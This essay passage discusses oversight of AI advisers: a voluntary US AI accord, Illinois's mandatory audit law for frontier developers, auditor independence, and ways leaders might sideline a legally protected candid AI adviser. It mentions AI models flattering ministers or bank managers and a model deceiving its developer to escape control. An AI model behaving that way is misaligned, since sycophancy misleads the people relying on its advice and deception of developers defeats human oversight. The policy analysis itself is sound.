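The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single method of testing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing". The accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems they should not as dangers. It also asks companies to monitor "alignment", which broadly means whether a model does what its makers intend. An auditor could count sycophancy as a failure of alignment, but the accord does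 not require auditors to look for it.

Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory. Its law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and from 2028 it requires annual audits for developers of the most advanced models if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report. California and New York have similar laws on advanced AI but require no such audit.

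The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the law, forbids either of them to have a financial interest in the other and forbids the developer to make payment depend on the results. These rules are sensible, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The factory experiment in Gujarat suggests it would be better for a third party to assign the auditor and pay them from a common fund.

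Some critics doubt that anyone is ready to conduct the audits. In a 2026 column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. TechNet's objection would be stronger against an audit of whether advice is "objective" than against one that measures how much recommendations change when a superior's bonus is at stake.

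The Illinois law is not aimed at candor either. The General Assembly's text defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a model that helps to make weapons, commits serious crimes without human supervision or escapes control. Flattery that ruined a bank would not qualify, however large the loss. Flattery that led a president into a lawful war would not qualify either, because the text excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Deception by a model counts as a safety incident only when the model deceives its developer to escape control, so misleading advice to a customer is not covered.

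Both the accord and the Illinois law also examine the developer, but much of the danger to candor arises after the sale. A model can pass its audit and then start flattering a minister because an aide changed its instructions. The auditors that AI companies are now hiring could usefully check that a model is candid when it leaves the developer, but someone else would have to check what the ministry or the bank does with it.

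### Getting around a protected adviser

Owners who cannot corrupt a protected adviser may stop consulting it. If a bank's managers expect an unwelcome estimate of its losses, they can choose not to request one. A law can require certain questions before certain decisions, as Britain does with forecasts before major tax changes. The list should be short, because officials who must consult the adviser about everything will treat its answers as a formality. Records of requests also help, because an investigator would want to know why a minister asked for a risk estimate before each of the last 20 projects but not before the one that failed.

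A leader can also consult another model in private. The experience of American banks shows that a regulator can punish the use of private channels, although evasion had become normal before the regulator acted. The law has long required banks to keep business messages, but many employees avoided the rule by using WhatsApp and personal texts. Since 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission has fined more than 100 firms over $2 billion in total for failing to keep these messages.

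The equivalent rule for the White House, a 2014 law, requires the president and staff to copy official messages from private accounts into an official one within 20 days. It defines those messages as communications between individuals, so it probably doesn't cover questions to a chatbot on a personal phone. Congress could extend the law to AI, and a duty to copy these exchanges into the official records would be enough. Congress should not forbid private consultation altogether, because a president who wants a second opinion may have good reason to distrust the first.

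The hardest evasion to prevent is keeping the protected adviser for show. A principal can ask all the required questions, file the answers unread and follow a more agreeable model. The records may reveal this over time. Suppose a principal who takes the adviser seriously changes one plan in five after it objects. The chance of that principal changing nothing after 30 objections is about 0.1% (0.8³⁰), so such a record strongly suggests that the principal is ignoring the adviser. The enforcer should respond with questions rather than a penalty, because the principal is entitled to reject advice and a penalty would only encourage token changes to unimportant plans.

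An adviser kept for show can do harm as well as waste money, because the leader can quote it only when it agrees. Voters who know that the law protects the adviser's candor will give the quotation extra weight. A leader who publishes one of the adviser's answers should have to publish the question, the instructions in force and every other answer the adviser gave to that question, apart from genuine secrets. South Koreans could then have seen whether President Lee framed his question to Gemini to get the answer he wanted.
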